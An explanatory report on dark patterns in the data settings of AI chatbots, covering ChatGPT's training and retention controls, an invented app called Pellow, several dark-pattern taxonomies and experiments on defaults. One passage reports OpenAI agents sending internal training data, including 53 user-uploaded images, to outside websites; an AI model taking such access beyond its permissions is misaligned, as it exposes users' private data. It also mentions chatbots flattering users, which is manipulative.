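# Dark patterns in the data settings of AI products

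## What is a dark pattern, and what do the data settings of AI products control?

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make, or makes the choice they want hard to carry out. Examples include a cookie banner that lets people accept with one large button but makes them go through several menus to refuse, and a subscription that takes a minute to start but requires a phone call to cancel. Some designers prefer the term "deceptive design."

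AI chat products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the coding assistants that run on the same models, have data-use controls, which are the settings, forms and prompts that let users allow or refuse a use of their data. People type things into a chatbot that they would not type into a shopping site, such as symptoms, a draft resignation letter or an employer's source code. The company that runs the chatbot may keep that text, let staff read it, train its next model on it or use it for advertising. A few settings determine how much of this happens, so it matters where the company puts them and what their defaults are.

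### What counts as a dark pattern

The user-experience designer Harry Brignull proposed the term "dark pattern" in a blog post of 8 July 2010. In *Dark Patterns*, Brignull (2010) wrote that most bad design comes from laziness or error, and he wanted a name for design carefully crafted, with a good grasp of psychology, to trick users. His examples included low-cost airlines that slipped insurance into the customer's basket and mailing lists that required a long-forgotten password to unsubscribe. He also singled out Facebook for privacy settings that made it hard to move content out of wider view. He left out plain scams because he was interested in what above-board companies do.

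As researchers adopted the term, its definitions multiplied, and by 2019 *Dark Patterns at Scale* described it as a "catch-all term". In *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?*, Mathur and colleagues (2021) collected 19 definitions from academic papers, official reports and American legislation, and found no element common to all of them. They concluded that the literature shares two themes: the designs either change the choices available to users or manipulate the information that reaches them. The paper does not propose a definition of its own.

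Some of the 19 definitions require deception, which would be a bad requirement for data settings because a company can describe a training switch truthfully and still put it where few people will look. Mathur and colleagues make a similar point about the wider literature, in which many of the standard examples are honest with the user, though infuriating. Eight of the definitions require that the designer acted on purpose. People outside a company usually can't tell why a switch ended up where it did, though an experiment can measure its effect on people's choices. The European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, avoids this problem by covering practices that distort those choices "either on purpose or in effect", as quoted in *Regulating Dark Patterns* (2023).

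Consumer law generally defines dark patterns more narrowly than design research does. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights nonprofit in Washington, explains that legal definitions centre on unfair and deceptive trade practices, in which a company induces somebody to hand over a thing of value such as money or data. Design researchers also count psychological and cumulative harms that consumer law may not reach. "Deceptive" has a narrow technical meaning in US federal law, so American lawyers would use the phrase "deceptive pattern" with caution, according to Brignull's *A primer on design industry terminology*. Joshi and colleagues list coercion as a dark pattern, while the legal analysis in *Regulating Dark Patterns* excludes it, on the ground that dark patterns work through biases in judgment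 and coercion does not need any. A designer can therefore call a settings screen a dark pattern without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

This report covers only the settings and prompts that govern data, which is a narrower subject than dark patterns in chatbots. Many of the 37 patterns that Joshi and colleagues describe concern the conversation itself, such as chatbots flattering users, simulating affection or prolonging the exchange. The two subjects overlap, because a user who keeps chatting gives the company more text. But they need different remedies, because a better settings screen does not stop a chatbot from flattering users, and users of a blunt chatbot still need to know where their text goes.

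### What happens to one message

Suppose someone with a personal ChatGPT account pastes in blood test results and asks what they mean. ChatGPT is a convenient example because its maker, OpenAI, describes most of the stages on its help pages. The details below are as of late 2026, and some differ at other providers.

The message goes to servers run by OpenAI or its contractors, in the United States and elsewhere, and the conversation stays in the user's chat history until the user deletes it. OpenAI says it erases deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, unless it has to keep them for security or legal reasons, or has already removed the identifying details and separated the chats from the account. Users can also open a temporary chat, which stays out of the history and is not used for training, though OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days. Saving a temporary chat turns it into an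 ordinary one.

OpenAI keeps the 30-day copy for safety purposes, and users have the least control over how their data is used for safety. The company may send portions of conversations to contractors for safety work, and its staff may open chats to investigate abuse. In rare, high-risk situations, some safety features also use limited context from a user's conversations, even if the user has turned off memory and personalisation. A fair argument for this is that the people most eager to turn off abuse detection would include abusers.

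A person may also read private material in a chat, such as a blood test. OpenAI says authorised staff and contractors may look at a chat for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models. Opting out of training removes only the last reason. OpenAI restricts and logs this access, and asks users not to enter sensitive information they would not want reviewed or used. Few users probably think of that request when they type. Joshi and colleagues argue that the chat format suggests a private exchange, and that the screen rarely shows that employees can see it.

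Data settings also control whether user data is used for training, the process that builds or adjusts the model behind the product. In ChatGPT, the main control is a switch labelled "Improve the model for everyone", in the data controls section of the settings menu. It is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Turning it off leaves the chat history intact. If a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, OpenAI may use the entire conversation for training, even if the user has opted out. Voice conversations have their own control, and so do the files and other context that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can see while it works.

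Memory is easy to confuse with training. Memory carries details from a user's earlier conversations into later answers to the same user, so ChatGPT might bring up a blood test they mentioned when they ask for a recipe next month. Training changes a model that everybody uses. OpenAI puts the memory setting under personalisation and the training setting under data controls, so a user who switches off only memory to keep the blood test private has left it available for training.

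The last stage is advertising. OpenAI says that it does not sell user data or share ChatGPT conversations with advertisers, and where it shows ads it offers separate controls over how it personalises them. A promise not to share data still allows the company to use that data itself, so the ad controls need separate scrutiny. This matters more at companies with many products. Stanford's *Study exposes privacy risks of AI chatbot conversations* reported in October 2025 that Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, and her team had compared the privacy documents of six US developers. They found that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon routinely merge chatbot interactions with data from their other services. In King's hypothetical example, a user asks for heart-friendly dinner ideas, the system classes that user as vulnerable in health, and ads for medication follow.

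### Why companies want the text, and why they cannot easily give it back

OpenAI says it trains on users' content because models improve with exposure to real problems. According to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*, this training makes the models more accurate, more capable and safer, and also teaches the company what people need. This is plausible, because the public web contains plenty of finished writing but relatively little that shows what people ask a chatbot, how they rephrase when an answer doesn't help, and where they give up. According to Stanford, developers also feed chats back into their models to win market share.

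A model is a very large collection of numbers, its weights, and training adjusts them a little at a time. In the simplest version, a training step on a piece of text $x$ changes the weights from $w$ to

$$w' = w - \eta \, \nabla L(w, x)$$

where $L(w, x)$ measures how badly the model with weights $w$ predicts the text, $\nabla L$ is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. The text then drops out of the picture. No entry in the finished model holds the blood test, so the company has nothing to look up and delete. Nor can it simply add back the small change that the blood test caused, because the next step started from $w'$, the one after that started from the result, and so on through an enormous number of steps. Every later adjustment would have come out slightly differently without that text.

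The sure way to remove a text's influence from a model is to go back to a copy saved before the model was trained on that text and repeat all later training without it. For a large model, this may cost most of what the original training did. Researchers have proposed cheaper approximations, called machine unlearning, but it is hard to confirm that they have removed the influence.

The leftover influence may matter little for one chat. OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's answers sometimes include personal information, but its *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* ties this to people whose details appear many times on the public internet, such as public figures. A blood test that one user pasted once is a much weaker signal, so a model is presumably unlikely to recite it.

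Stored training data is a more concrete worry. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had sent material from its internal training and testing systems to outside websites. The material included 53 images that people had uploaded to ChatGPT, which the agents posted to image-hosting sites at unlisted addresses. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* that all of the images came from users who had not opted out of training. The agents had obtained the files themselves, and nothing had leaked from a model's weights.

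OpenAI first removes account details from such data, then runs a filter that strips out names, contact details and account numbers, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*. People familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that the result may still contain personal details. For example, the filter would presumably remove the name from a blood test but leave the results. The cleaning can also prevent OpenAI from tracing data to its owner, and the company said it could not link the 53 images back to user accounts. A company that cannot tell whose data it holds cannot remove that data when the owner changes their mind, which is also why deleting a chat does not delete copies that OpenAI has already separated from the account.

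For these reasons an opt-out usually covers only future conversations. OpenAI promises that once a user opts out, "new conversations will not be used to train our models", and the version of that page dated 13 March 2026 used the same words. The technical argument does not fully justify what the policy leaves out, however. Some old chats in a user's history will not yet have been used to train any model. A company could exclude those from the next round of training, but OpenAI's promise does not mention them.

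### Defaults and plans

Because past data use is so hard to undo, the default, meaning what happens if the user does nothing, matters a great deal. Under opt-out, the company uses the data unless the user refuses, while under opt-in it uses the data only if the user agrees. Both can use the same switch with the same label and differ only in its starting position. With opt-out, a user who finds the switch after six months and turns it off protects only the data from the seventh month onwards.

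Individuals usually have to opt out if they don't want AI companies to train on their chats. King's team found in 2025 that all six developers it studied (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) trained on users' chats by default, and Stanford noted that some of them offered no way to refuse. A year later, most major chatbots still trained on consumer conversations by default, according to *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026).

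The default is reversed for organisations. Providers sell them commercial plans, including programming access for developers, under separate terms from the consumer plans sold to individuals. OpenAI does not train on content from its Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces or its programming interface unless the organisation opts in. Plus and Pro are consumer plans, even though subscribers pay for them. Our patient's blood test would therefore be available for training if pasted into a personal Pro account, but excluded by default if pasted into an employer's workspace.

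King's team recommends affirmative opt-in for training on chats. Business plans that already use opt-in are weaker evidence than they seem that a provider could manage with it for everyone. OpenAI can exempt its corporate customers partly because it continues to receive consumer conversations, and its help pages don't show how many individuals would agree to training if OpenAI had to ask them first.

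## Which design features make a data control hard to find, understand or use?

How many people stay with a default depends partly on whether the rest of the design keeps them from noticing a choice, understanding it or carrying it out. Eight features can do this: preselection, a prominent accept button beside a small switch, a control several menus deep, a label that hides a setting's effect, one choice split over several switches or documents, bundling, settings that do not persist, and the lack of any control.

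Pellow, an invented chatbot, has all eight features. When someone first opens the app, a welcome panel shows a wide blue button labelled "Accept and continue". Above it is a switch, already on, labelled "Better Answers" in small grey type. The switch lets Pellow train its models on the user's chats. To change it later, the user has to tap the profile picture, then Settings, Account, Experience and Advanced. Voice recordings have their own switch on another page, and uploaded files need a web form that only the privacy policy links to. Turning off Better Answers also turns off the chat history, and each app update turns Better Answers back on. No setting stops Pellow's staff from reading chats.

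### Four lists of patterns

Researchers and regulators have named most of these features, but their terms differ. *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design* (Gray, Kou and colleagues, 2018) sorts 118 examples of dark patterns, mostly from social media and designers' blogs, into five strategies: nagging (interrupting the user repeatedly), obstruction (making a task harder than it needs to be), sneaking (hiding or delaying relevant information), interface interference (designing the screen to favor some options) and forced action (requiring users to do one thing before they can do another).

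The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, lists 16 patterns in six categories in its *Guidelines 03/2022 on Deceptive design patterns in social media platform interfaces* (2023). Overloading buries people in requests or options, and skipping leads them to forget about data protection. Stirring plays on emotions or uses visual nudges. Obstructing blocks people, fickle design is inconsistent, and "left in the dark" covers hidden or unclear information. The guidelines advise social media companies on EU data protection law, but they also fit chatbot settings well because they deal with data choices throughout.

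The EDPB coined many of its own names for dark patterns. In *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge*, Gray, Teixeira Santos and colleagues (2024) objected that this cut the link to earlier research, and they set out to build a shared vocabulary. They merged 262 patterns from ten existing lists, five by researchers and designers and five by regulators, into 65 types (64 according to the abstract). The types sit on three levels, from general strategies such as obstruction to specific arrangements on a screen. Their definitions do not depend on designers' intentions, whereas the 2018 definition of obstruction required an intent to dissuade.

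In May 2026, Joshi and colleagues published the fourth list, the 37 patterns from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT). It is the only list of the four made for chatbots.

### How the welcome panel gets a yes

Pellow's switch for model training is on by default, so a user who never noticed it has the same setting as one who would gladly help train the model, and Pellow cannot tell them apart. Preselection works through inertia and trust. Gray and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that people are more likely to go along with a default if they believe the product has their interests in mind.

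It is less obvious when a default counts as a dark pattern, since every switch needs a starting position. The 2018 definition of preselection covers any option selected before the user acts. Read literally, that includes a training switch that starts off. The 2024 ontology uses a narrower type called Bad Defaults, for settings that people must actively change to avoid harm or unintended disclosure. The EDPB describes a similar pattern, "deceptive snugness", in which the most data-invasive options are on by default. Pellow's switch fits both of the later definitions only because it starts on.

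The blue "Accept and continue" button makes the preselection more effective. Someone who has just installed a chatbot wants to ask it something, and the button looks like the way to start. Tapping it opens the app and also confirms the switch above. Refusing takes an extra action that nothing on the panel prompts. The same button would do no harm if the switch were off by default, so a reviewer has to judge the two together.

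Gray and colleagues use the term "false hierarchy" for a design that gives one option more visual weight than another that should be its equal. In their example, an installer offered an "express" option marked as recommended, next to a "custom" option in grey text that looked disabled but still worked. Joshi and colleagues found a similar layout in a ChatGPT pop-up that suggested taking a break. "Keep chatting" was a large black button, while the option to stop was small text reading "This was helpful". That pop-up doesn't concern data, but the same layout would work on a consent prompt.

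### Finding and understanding the switch

If the user later wants to stop the training, refusing takes six taps, counting the one on the switch itself, while accepting took one. The EDPB uses the term "longer than necessary" for a protective choice that needs more steps than the data-invasive one. It sets no maximum and says only that the number of steps should be as low as possible. A fixed limit would be hard to justify, since an app with eighty settings cannot put them all on the first page. Comparing the two routes is fairer because it shows whether the company put "accept" on a screen everyone sees but left "refuse" five menus down.

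Counting taps still understates the difficulty, because users may not know the way. At each level of Pellow's menu, the user has to guess which heading leads to the training control, and a wrong guess adds several taps. The EDPB gives the example of a menu with separate tabs for "data protection", "safety", "content", "privacy" and "your preferences", any of which might hold the control for who sees a photo. Users also won't look for a control unless they suspect it exists, and nothing in Pellow after the welcome panel suggests that one does.

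An unclear label can keep users from recognising a control even when they see it. "Better Answers" describes a benefit but omits that the company trains on the user's chats. A user who reaches the Advanced page could easily mistake the switch for a quality setting and leave it on. ChatGPT's label "Improve the model for everyone" also describes a purpose without mentioning the conversations used for it, though it does mention the model. The EDPB would class such labels as ambiguous wording. It uses a separate term, "decontextualising", for a clear control on a page where users would not expect it, such as an account deletion link under a tab called "Your XY Data".

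Other labels mislead users about what their choices will do. The 2024 ontology includes trick questions, which rely on confusing wording or double negatives, and "feedforward ambiguity", in which a choice leads to a result the user could not have predicted. In one of the EDPB's invented examples, a user switches off location data for advertising, and the platform confirms that it has turned off geolocation "but your location will still be used", which would leave most people unsure what they had changed.

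Apple's iOS 6, an old version of the iPhone's operating system, combined several of these features. According to Gray and colleagues, its advertising-tracking option was on by default, sat in an obscure part of the settings menu and had confusing wording. Apple later moved the option to a more relevant place and reworded it. Real screens typically combine features in this way, which is one reason the classifications differ on where to put an example.

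Splitting one choice over several controls leads people to stop before they have changed them all. A Pellow user who turns off Better Answers will reasonably think they have finished, but their voice recordings and uploaded files remain available for training. The EDPB argues that people expect related settings to be next to each other, and that fairness requires a platform to point out similar settings when a user changes one. It calls settings scattered over unconnected pages a "privacy maze".

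There is a decent argument for separate switches, though, since a person may be happy to contribute typed questions but not recordings of their voice. The EDPB suggests grouping options that serve the same purpose, so that people can change them together or one at a time. Pellow could put "Train on my data" at the top of a page, with text, voice and files underneath.

### When finding the switch is not enough

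Bundling deters people from using a control they have already found and understood. Pellow's users can stop the training only by giving up their chat history, which may hold months of useful work. Gray and colleagues treated this kind of design as forced action. In one of their examples, people who wanted to unsubscribe from a Salesforce newsletter first had to accept a privacy statement that let the company sell their information abroad. The 2024 ontology uses "Bundling" to mean selling several products as a package, so anyone searching the literature for that term will mostly find work on pricing.

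Joshi and colleagues classify bundling as Coercion. They cite a researcher who lost two years of work because turning off ChatGPT's "data consent" option deleted the chat history. ChatGPT's current switch leaves the history intact, so the case mainly shows the harm bundling can do.

Settings that do not persist make a refusal temporary. Pellow silently turns the switch back on with each update. The user has to notice, go back through the five menus and refuse again, which does not undo any training on their chats in the meantime. A setting can also fail to carry over from a phone to a laptop. The EDPB mentions a worse variant, in which the user unticks a box and nothing visibly changes, so they cannot tell whether the system has recorded the choice.

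A company can get a similar result openly by asking again until the user agrees. The EDPB calls this continuous prompting, and the research literature calls it nagging. A yes ends the questions, but a no only postpones the next one. Suppose that each prompt has a chance $p$ of getting a yes from somebody who would rather refuse, through weariness or a slip of the thumb. After $n$ prompts, the chance that this person has agreed is

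$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p$ at 5% and one prompt a month, the chance of agreeing at least once is 46% after a year. The 5% is invented, and the formula assumes that $p$ is the same for every prompt. In practice, $p$ would probably rise as people grew tired of being asked. Repeated prompts could also work in the user's favour if companies regularly asked people who had agreed whether they wanted to stop, but the EDPB thinks companies are unlikely to do this.

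Finally, there may be no control at all. No Pellow setting stops staff from reading chats. Among real products, Meta AI does not let users opt out of training on their chats, according to Joshi and colleagues. This case fits the theory poorly, because a dark pattern steers a choice and here users have none. The missing control becomes deceptive when the rest of the interface implies that one exists, for example through a page called "Your privacy choices" that omits the use people care about most. Some missing controls are defensible, such as the lack of a switch for abuse detection. It is better to tell users that they cannot turn something off than to give them a switch that does nothing.

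The table gives the nearest match for each feature in the four lists.

| Feature | Gray and colleagues, 2018 | EDPB, 2023 | Gray and colleagues, 2024 | Joshi and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preselection | Preselection | Deceptive snugness | Bad Defaults | Bad Defaults, Default Sharing |
| Prominent accept button | False hierarchy | Hidden in plain sight | False Hierarchy | Reduced Friction |
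| Control deep in the menus | Obstruction, hidden information | Privacy maze, longer than necessary | Privacy Maze | Mentioned under Bad Defaults |
| Label that hides the effect | Trick questions | Ambiguous wording, decontextualising | Trick Questions, Feedforward Ambiguity | Disguised Data Collection |
| One choice split up | No close match | Privacy maze, too many options | Privacy Maze, Choice Overload | No close match |
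| Bundling | Forced action | No close match | Forced Action | Coercion |
| Settings that do not persist | Nagging | Continuous prompting, inconsistent interface | Nagging | No close match |
| No control at all | No close match | Dead end | Dead End | Disguised Data Collection |

The gaps are mostly in the lower half. The older lists came from shops, games and social networks, where the usual question was whether a person had agreed to something on one screen. A training setting stays in effect for years and covers several kinds of data, so more can go wrong after that first screen.

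### What the CDT taxonomy can show

Joshi and colleagues collected dark patterns that researchers had described in other technologies and kept the ones that could apply to chatbots. They worked out how each might appear in a chatbot, looked for examples in current products, and grouped the results into five areas. The examples come from press reports, other public sources, and the team's own trial conversations. The team warns that a chatbot's replies vary between sessions and models, so these conversations illustrate a pattern, and other people may not get the same reply.

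In one trial, researchers asked ChatGPT to help make sense of lab results. It answered, offered to interpret the report if the user shared it, and suggested leaving out the name and ID number. The researchers class this as Safety Blackmail, a pattern in which a service uses a stressful moment to ask for more data than it needs. Others might call it a helpful answer with a sensible privacy warning. One conversation is not enough to determine which reading is better, or how often ChatGPT makes such an offer to people who do not need it.

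This method shows which patterns are possible in a chatbot. Finding out how common they are would require choosing a sample of products, checking each one for each pattern by fixed rules and counting the results. Joshi and colleagues did not do this, and they had no real case to report for two of their patterns. They had no evidence of companies targeting users when they are vulnerable, and nobody had yet observed a chatbot that makes users pay to avoid losing something they already have. Their recommendations still refer to the "prevalence" of dark patterns in chatbot design, which the method does not support. The number 37 is a count of names, and four of the 33 rows in the full table hold two names each.

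Three of the patterns directly concern data controls. Default Sharing means that the company stores all of a user's data from the start and circulates it internally, as with ChatGPT's saved chat history. Bad Defaults means that a preselected setting favours the company, and the main example is training that stays on until the user turns it off. The two overlap, since the summary table also illustrates Default Sharing with messages kept for future training. The clearest difference is that Bad Defaults requires a setting, whereas Default Sharing can occur even when the user has none to change.

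Saved chats are a weak example of a dark pattern because many people want to find last week's conversation. Joshi and colleagues accept in general terms that users may want some of the designs they list. The same defense applies much less to training on chats, which does nothing for the user's chat history.

Difficult to Delete covers services that make it cumbersome to remove an account and its data. The evidence here is indirect. Google keeps some information about a person's use of its services until that person deletes the whole Google account. Meta can train its AI on data from Facebook and Instagram, and users have little way out short of deleting those accounts. Both examples concern how much a deletion achieves, and neither shows that the deletion screens are slow or confusing.

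### A hidden control and a bad default need different repairs

Being hidden and being on by default are separate faults in a training setting, though critics often mention them together. Fixing one does not fix the other.

If Pellow moved its switch to the first page of the settings menu and renamed it "Train on my chats", anyone who opened the settings to refuse could do so in seconds. But if the switch were still on by default, the chats of people who never open the settings would still go into training.

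Now suppose Pellow leaves the switch five menus down but sets it to off by default. The control is just as hard to find, but nobody contributes chats by accident. Users who would like to contribute but can't find out how are worse off, and so is Pellow, which gets almost no data. Pellow would therefore have a good reason to make the switch easy to find and explain it. It had no such reason when the switch was on by default, because every user who failed to find it supplied training data.

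Companies can fix a hidden control by changing its location and wording. The EDPB suggests linking to a setting wherever users meet the related information, and gathering every data control on a single page that is easy to reach from the main menu. Companies can fix a bad default by changing the starting position, as Joshi and colleagues recommend when they ask for opt-in controls on training, or by using an active choice, in which the user must pick yes or no and the company preselects neither. An active choice solves both problems when the prompt appears, but users who change their minds later still need a control that is easy to find.

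Neither repair would fix Pellow's other problems. A user could see the switch, understand it and find it off, but still lose their chat history by keeping it off. Pellow would have to let users keep their history without allowing training on their chats. It would also have to add a control for staff access to chats, or tell users plainly that there isn't one.

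## How far do defaults and button design change what people choose?

Changing a default moved acceptance by more than eighty percentage points in one experiment and by almost nothing in others. Most of this research concerns cookie notices, survey sign-ups and a made-up subscription. None of the experiments below tested a chatbot's setting for allowing training on user data.

### A subscription nobody asked for

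In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Luguri and Strahilevitz tried to sell American adults a service of doubtful value. Participants spent ten minutes answering questions about themselves and their attitudes to privacy. The researchers then claimed to have identified each participant and signed them up for a data protection plan that would be free at first and then carry a monthly fee. No one paid anything, and the researchers explained the deception at the end.

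Participants in the control group could simply accept or decline. In the mild version, the options were "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options". Anyone who chose the second then had to select a statement that they did not wish to protect their data or credit history. The aggressive version added up to three screens of information, each with a ten-second countdown, and a final prompt where clicking "No, cancel" counted as accepting the plan.

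Strahilevitz (2022), in a presentation to California's privacy regulator, reported acceptance rates of 11% for the control group, 26% for the mild version and 42% for the aggressive one. Counting participants who quit partway as refusals lowers the last two figures to 25% and 37%. The aggressive version had a drawback for the seller, because 11.1% of people left the survey and 12.8% expressed anger. Under the mild version, only 1.5% left and 6.1% expressed anger, close to the control group's 5.7%. A company that tried both would probably keep the mild one.

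A second experiment, with 3,777 people, varied the features and the price separately. At $8.99 a month 19.8% accepted, and at $38.99 a month 17.3% did, a difference that could be due to chance. Half the participants also got a trick question, which asked whether they would prefer not to decline the plan. A third of them (33.4%) accepted the plan by answering yes, but only half of those people knew they had, so about one in six of those who got the question signed up without realising it. Most dark-pattern experiments cannot distinguish such mistakes from persuasion.

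Acceptance rose most among participants with no more than a high school diploma, from 7.2% without dark patterns to 17.8% with them. Among participants with a degree, it rose from 17.8% to 22%.

### Cookie notices

Cookie notices are closer to a training setting, since they ask for data rather than money. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) tested them on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site over three experiments. One experiment compared nine notices, each shown to about 4,000 people. Two of these listed the same categories of cookie, such as analytics and marketing, with a checkbox for each and a button to submit the choice. The boxes started ticked on one notice and empty on the other.

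Among visitors who accepted everything or declined everything, 83.55% accepted when the boxes started ticked, compared with 0.16% (two of 1,239) when the boxes started empty. Most visitors evidently pressed the button to dismiss the notice and left the boxes as they were.

Utz and colleagues checked the experimental result against February 2019 logs for 2,000 websites from Cookiebot, a company that supplies cookie consent notices. Over three million decisions, acceptance was 98.84% with pre-ticked boxes and 5.59% with empty ones. The logs are weaker evidence than the experiment because each website chose whether to tick the boxes in advance, and those that did may differ in other ways.

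Colour had a smaller effect. On a notice whose only button was "Accept", highlighting that button raised the share of visitors who clicked it from 39.2% to 50.8% on mobile and from 21.1% to 26.9% on desktop.

Moving the "reject all" button off the first page of a consent pop-up raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020). The researchers asked 40 people in the United States to install a browser extension that added consent pop-ups to their ordinary browsing. Everyone saw every design several times, which allowed the researchers to compare the same person's choices across designs. Whether the pop-up blocked the page or sat along its edge made no difference to consent. In 93.1% of cases people never went beyond the first page, and Nouwens and colleagues concluded that anything further in "might as well not exist".

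The participants were mostly young and university-educated, and many were recruited through a computer science mailing list. Nouwens and colleagues argue that this makes the result a best case, since the average user understands such notices less well. That is reasonable, but there were only forty participants, and they knew they were in a study about web tracking.

A larger test of the same idea found a smaller effect. For *Data Sharing and Website Competition* (2024), Farronato, Fradkin and Lin paid people to install an extension that replaced cookie notices with one of six designs and tried to apply their choices. Participants first visited sites the researchers picked, then browsed as usual for a week. With a neutral notice, "accept all" made up 62% of choices on the assigned sites and 55% in ordinary browsing. Hiding "reject all" behind another click cut rejections by 17.1% on the assigned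 sites and 9.4% in ordinary browsing. Putting "accept all" first raised acceptance by 2% to 3.3%, and greying out the other options raised it by less than 2%.

Farronato and colleagues also varied how often people saw a notice. One group saw a notice every ten minutes and the other every hour, and their choices did not differ. This is some evidence against the idea that repeated prompts wear people down until they agree. It is not decisive for chatbots, because each notice was for a new website, and none was repeated to someone who had just refused it.

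### How many people does the default decide for?

Suppose an experiment finds that $x$ percent of people share their data when sharing is on by default, and $y$ percent share when it is off by default. Then $x - y$ estimates the percentage who end up with whichever setting the company picked.

Everyone falls into one of four groups. A percentage $a$ would share under either default, and a percentage $n$ would refuse under either. A percentage $d$ would go along with the default, whatever it is. The rest, $f$, would defy it, sharing only when the default is off and refusing only when it is on. The people who share are then

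$$x = a + d, \qquad y = a + f$$

and subtracting one from the other gives

$$x - y = d - f$$

If no one acts out of defiance, $f$ is zero and $x - y$ is exactly the percentage whose outcome the default decides. If some people do, $d$ must be larger than $x - y$ to make up for them, so the difference is a minimum. There is also a maximum. The people in group $d$ all share when the default is on, so they cannot outnumber $x$, and they all refuse when it is off, so they cannot outnumber $100 - y$. Therefore

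$$x - y \;\le\; d \;\le\; \min(x,\ 100 - y)$$

For the German shop, $x$ is 83.55 and $y$ is 0.16, so $d$ lies between 83.39% and 83.55%. The range is narrow because almost nobody ticked the empty boxes, so almost nobody could have been choosing the opposite of whatever the default was. The default decided the outcome for about five in six of the people who submitted a clear answer.

In *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002) asked members of an online panel whether the researchers could contact them about more health surveys. When the question read "Notify me about more health surveys", 89.2% agreed if "Yes" was already selected and 59.9% if "No" was. The default therefore determined the answer for between 29.3% and 40.1% of people.

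Johnson and colleagues also asked the question with nothing selected, so that people had to answer, and 88.5% agreed. Nearly all of the 29-point difference therefore came from people who were willing to hear about more surveys but weren't signed up because "No" was already selected. The formula counts the people whose outcome depends on the default, but it doesn't show whether they got what they wanted.

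The same caution applies to cookies. Neither 0.16% nor 83.55% is a reliable estimate of the share of people who are content with tracking cookies, because both figures mostly reflect whether the box was already ticked. The American extension study also counts against the first figure, since more than half of the choices in it were "accept all" when the buttons were equal. Privacy advocates tend to quote figures like the first, and companies figures like the second.

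### Why people keep the default

Effort is the most obvious reason defaults affect choices. Suppose a user dislikes sharing data by an amount $v$, which is negative if they would be glad to share, and changing the setting takes effort $c$. If sharing is on by default, the user turns it off only when $v$ is greater than $c$. If it is off, the user turns it on only when $-v$ is greater than $c$. Everyone whose $v$ lies between $-c$ and $c$ keeps the default.

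This explains why a bad default and a hidden control make each other worse. Putting the switch five menus down raises $c$, so the range between $-c$ and $c$ widens and more people keep the default. It also explains how defaults can have large effects without fooling anyone, because many people may have a preference too mild to be worth two minutes of their time.

Effort cannot fully explain why people keep defaults. Johnson and colleagues' participants were already filling in a questionnaire, and changing the answer took one click. Defaults can also affect decisions that matter far more than the effort of changing them. Johnson and colleagues cite a study of an American employer's retirement plan, in which enrolment among new employees rose from 49% to 86% when enrolment became the default.

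People may also treat a default as advice, assuming that whoever wrote the form thinks most people should choose the preselected option. This is often sensible. The default font in a word processor, for example, is usually fine. It is less sensible when the company that sets the default benefits from it and the user does not know that. Moving the training switch to the first page of the settings would not help users who take the default as advice, because they would still leave it on.

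A third reason is that people are reluctant to give up the current state. Losses tend to weigh more heavily than equal gains, so people ask more to part with something than they would have paid to get it. Johnson and colleagues describe earlier research in which an option became more popular when it was the status quo, even if the researchers had picked it at random. The wording of a data setting can trigger this reluctance. Someone who turns off "Improve the model for everyone" may feel that they are withdrawing a contribution, whereas the privacy they would regain is hard to picture.

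Johnson and colleagues did not try to separate these causes, and the cookie studies cannot separate them either. In Nouwens and colleagues' follow-up survey, participants mentioned wanting to reach the site, doubting that the controls did anything, and fearing that the site would break if they refused. That fear is a fourth reason, and it is reasonable wherever a company takes a feature away from users who refuse.

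### Experiments that found little or nothing

Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues found no clear effect from three common dark patterns in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2021). They asked 228 people in the United Kingdom to visit eight invented news sites, supposedly to rate the sites' appearance. Each site opened with a consent request that used some, all or none of the three features: "Agree" already selected, "Agree" in blue, and the refusal hidden behind "Manage options". People agreed 93.8% of the time, and only 4% of participants gave different answers to different designs.

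With agreement this high, a dark pattern could sway at most about six more people in a hundred. Graßl and colleagues suggest that years of cookie notices had trained people to click "Agree" without thinking. Their estimates were also imprecise. They estimated that hiding the refusal option multiplied the odds of agreeing by about 2.5, but the margin of uncertainty included no effect.

They then repeated the experiment with 255 new people, changing each design feature to favour refusing. Agreement fell to 53.2%, and 36.1% of participants changed their answer from one design to another. Preselecting "Do Not Agree" roughly halved the odds of agreeing, and hiding "Agree" behind another click reduced them further, while colour again had no clear effect. So design may push people towards refusing even when they seem unaffected by designs that favour agreeing.

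Johnson and colleagues' result on defaults has held up less well. In *Defaults versus framing*, Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023) repeated the survey question with 1,920 Americans, about eight times the original sample, after publishing their analysis plan. The table gives the percentage who agreed to further contact in each study.

| Wording | Preselected answer | 2002 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
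| "Notify me" | Agree to contact | 89.2% | 93.1% |
| "Notify me" | None | 88.5% | 93.4% |
| "Notify me" | Refuse contact | 59.9% | 88.6% |
| "Do NOT notify me" | Agree to contact | 76.9% | 27.6% |
| "Do NOT notify me" | None | 70.8% | 25.3% |
| "Do NOT notify me" | Refuse contact | 44.2% | 33.6% |

Averaged over both wordings, 60.5% of people agreed when agreement was the default and 61.1% agreed when refusal was the default. With the positive wording, the default still had an effect in the expected direction, but the effect had shrunk from 29 points to 4.5.

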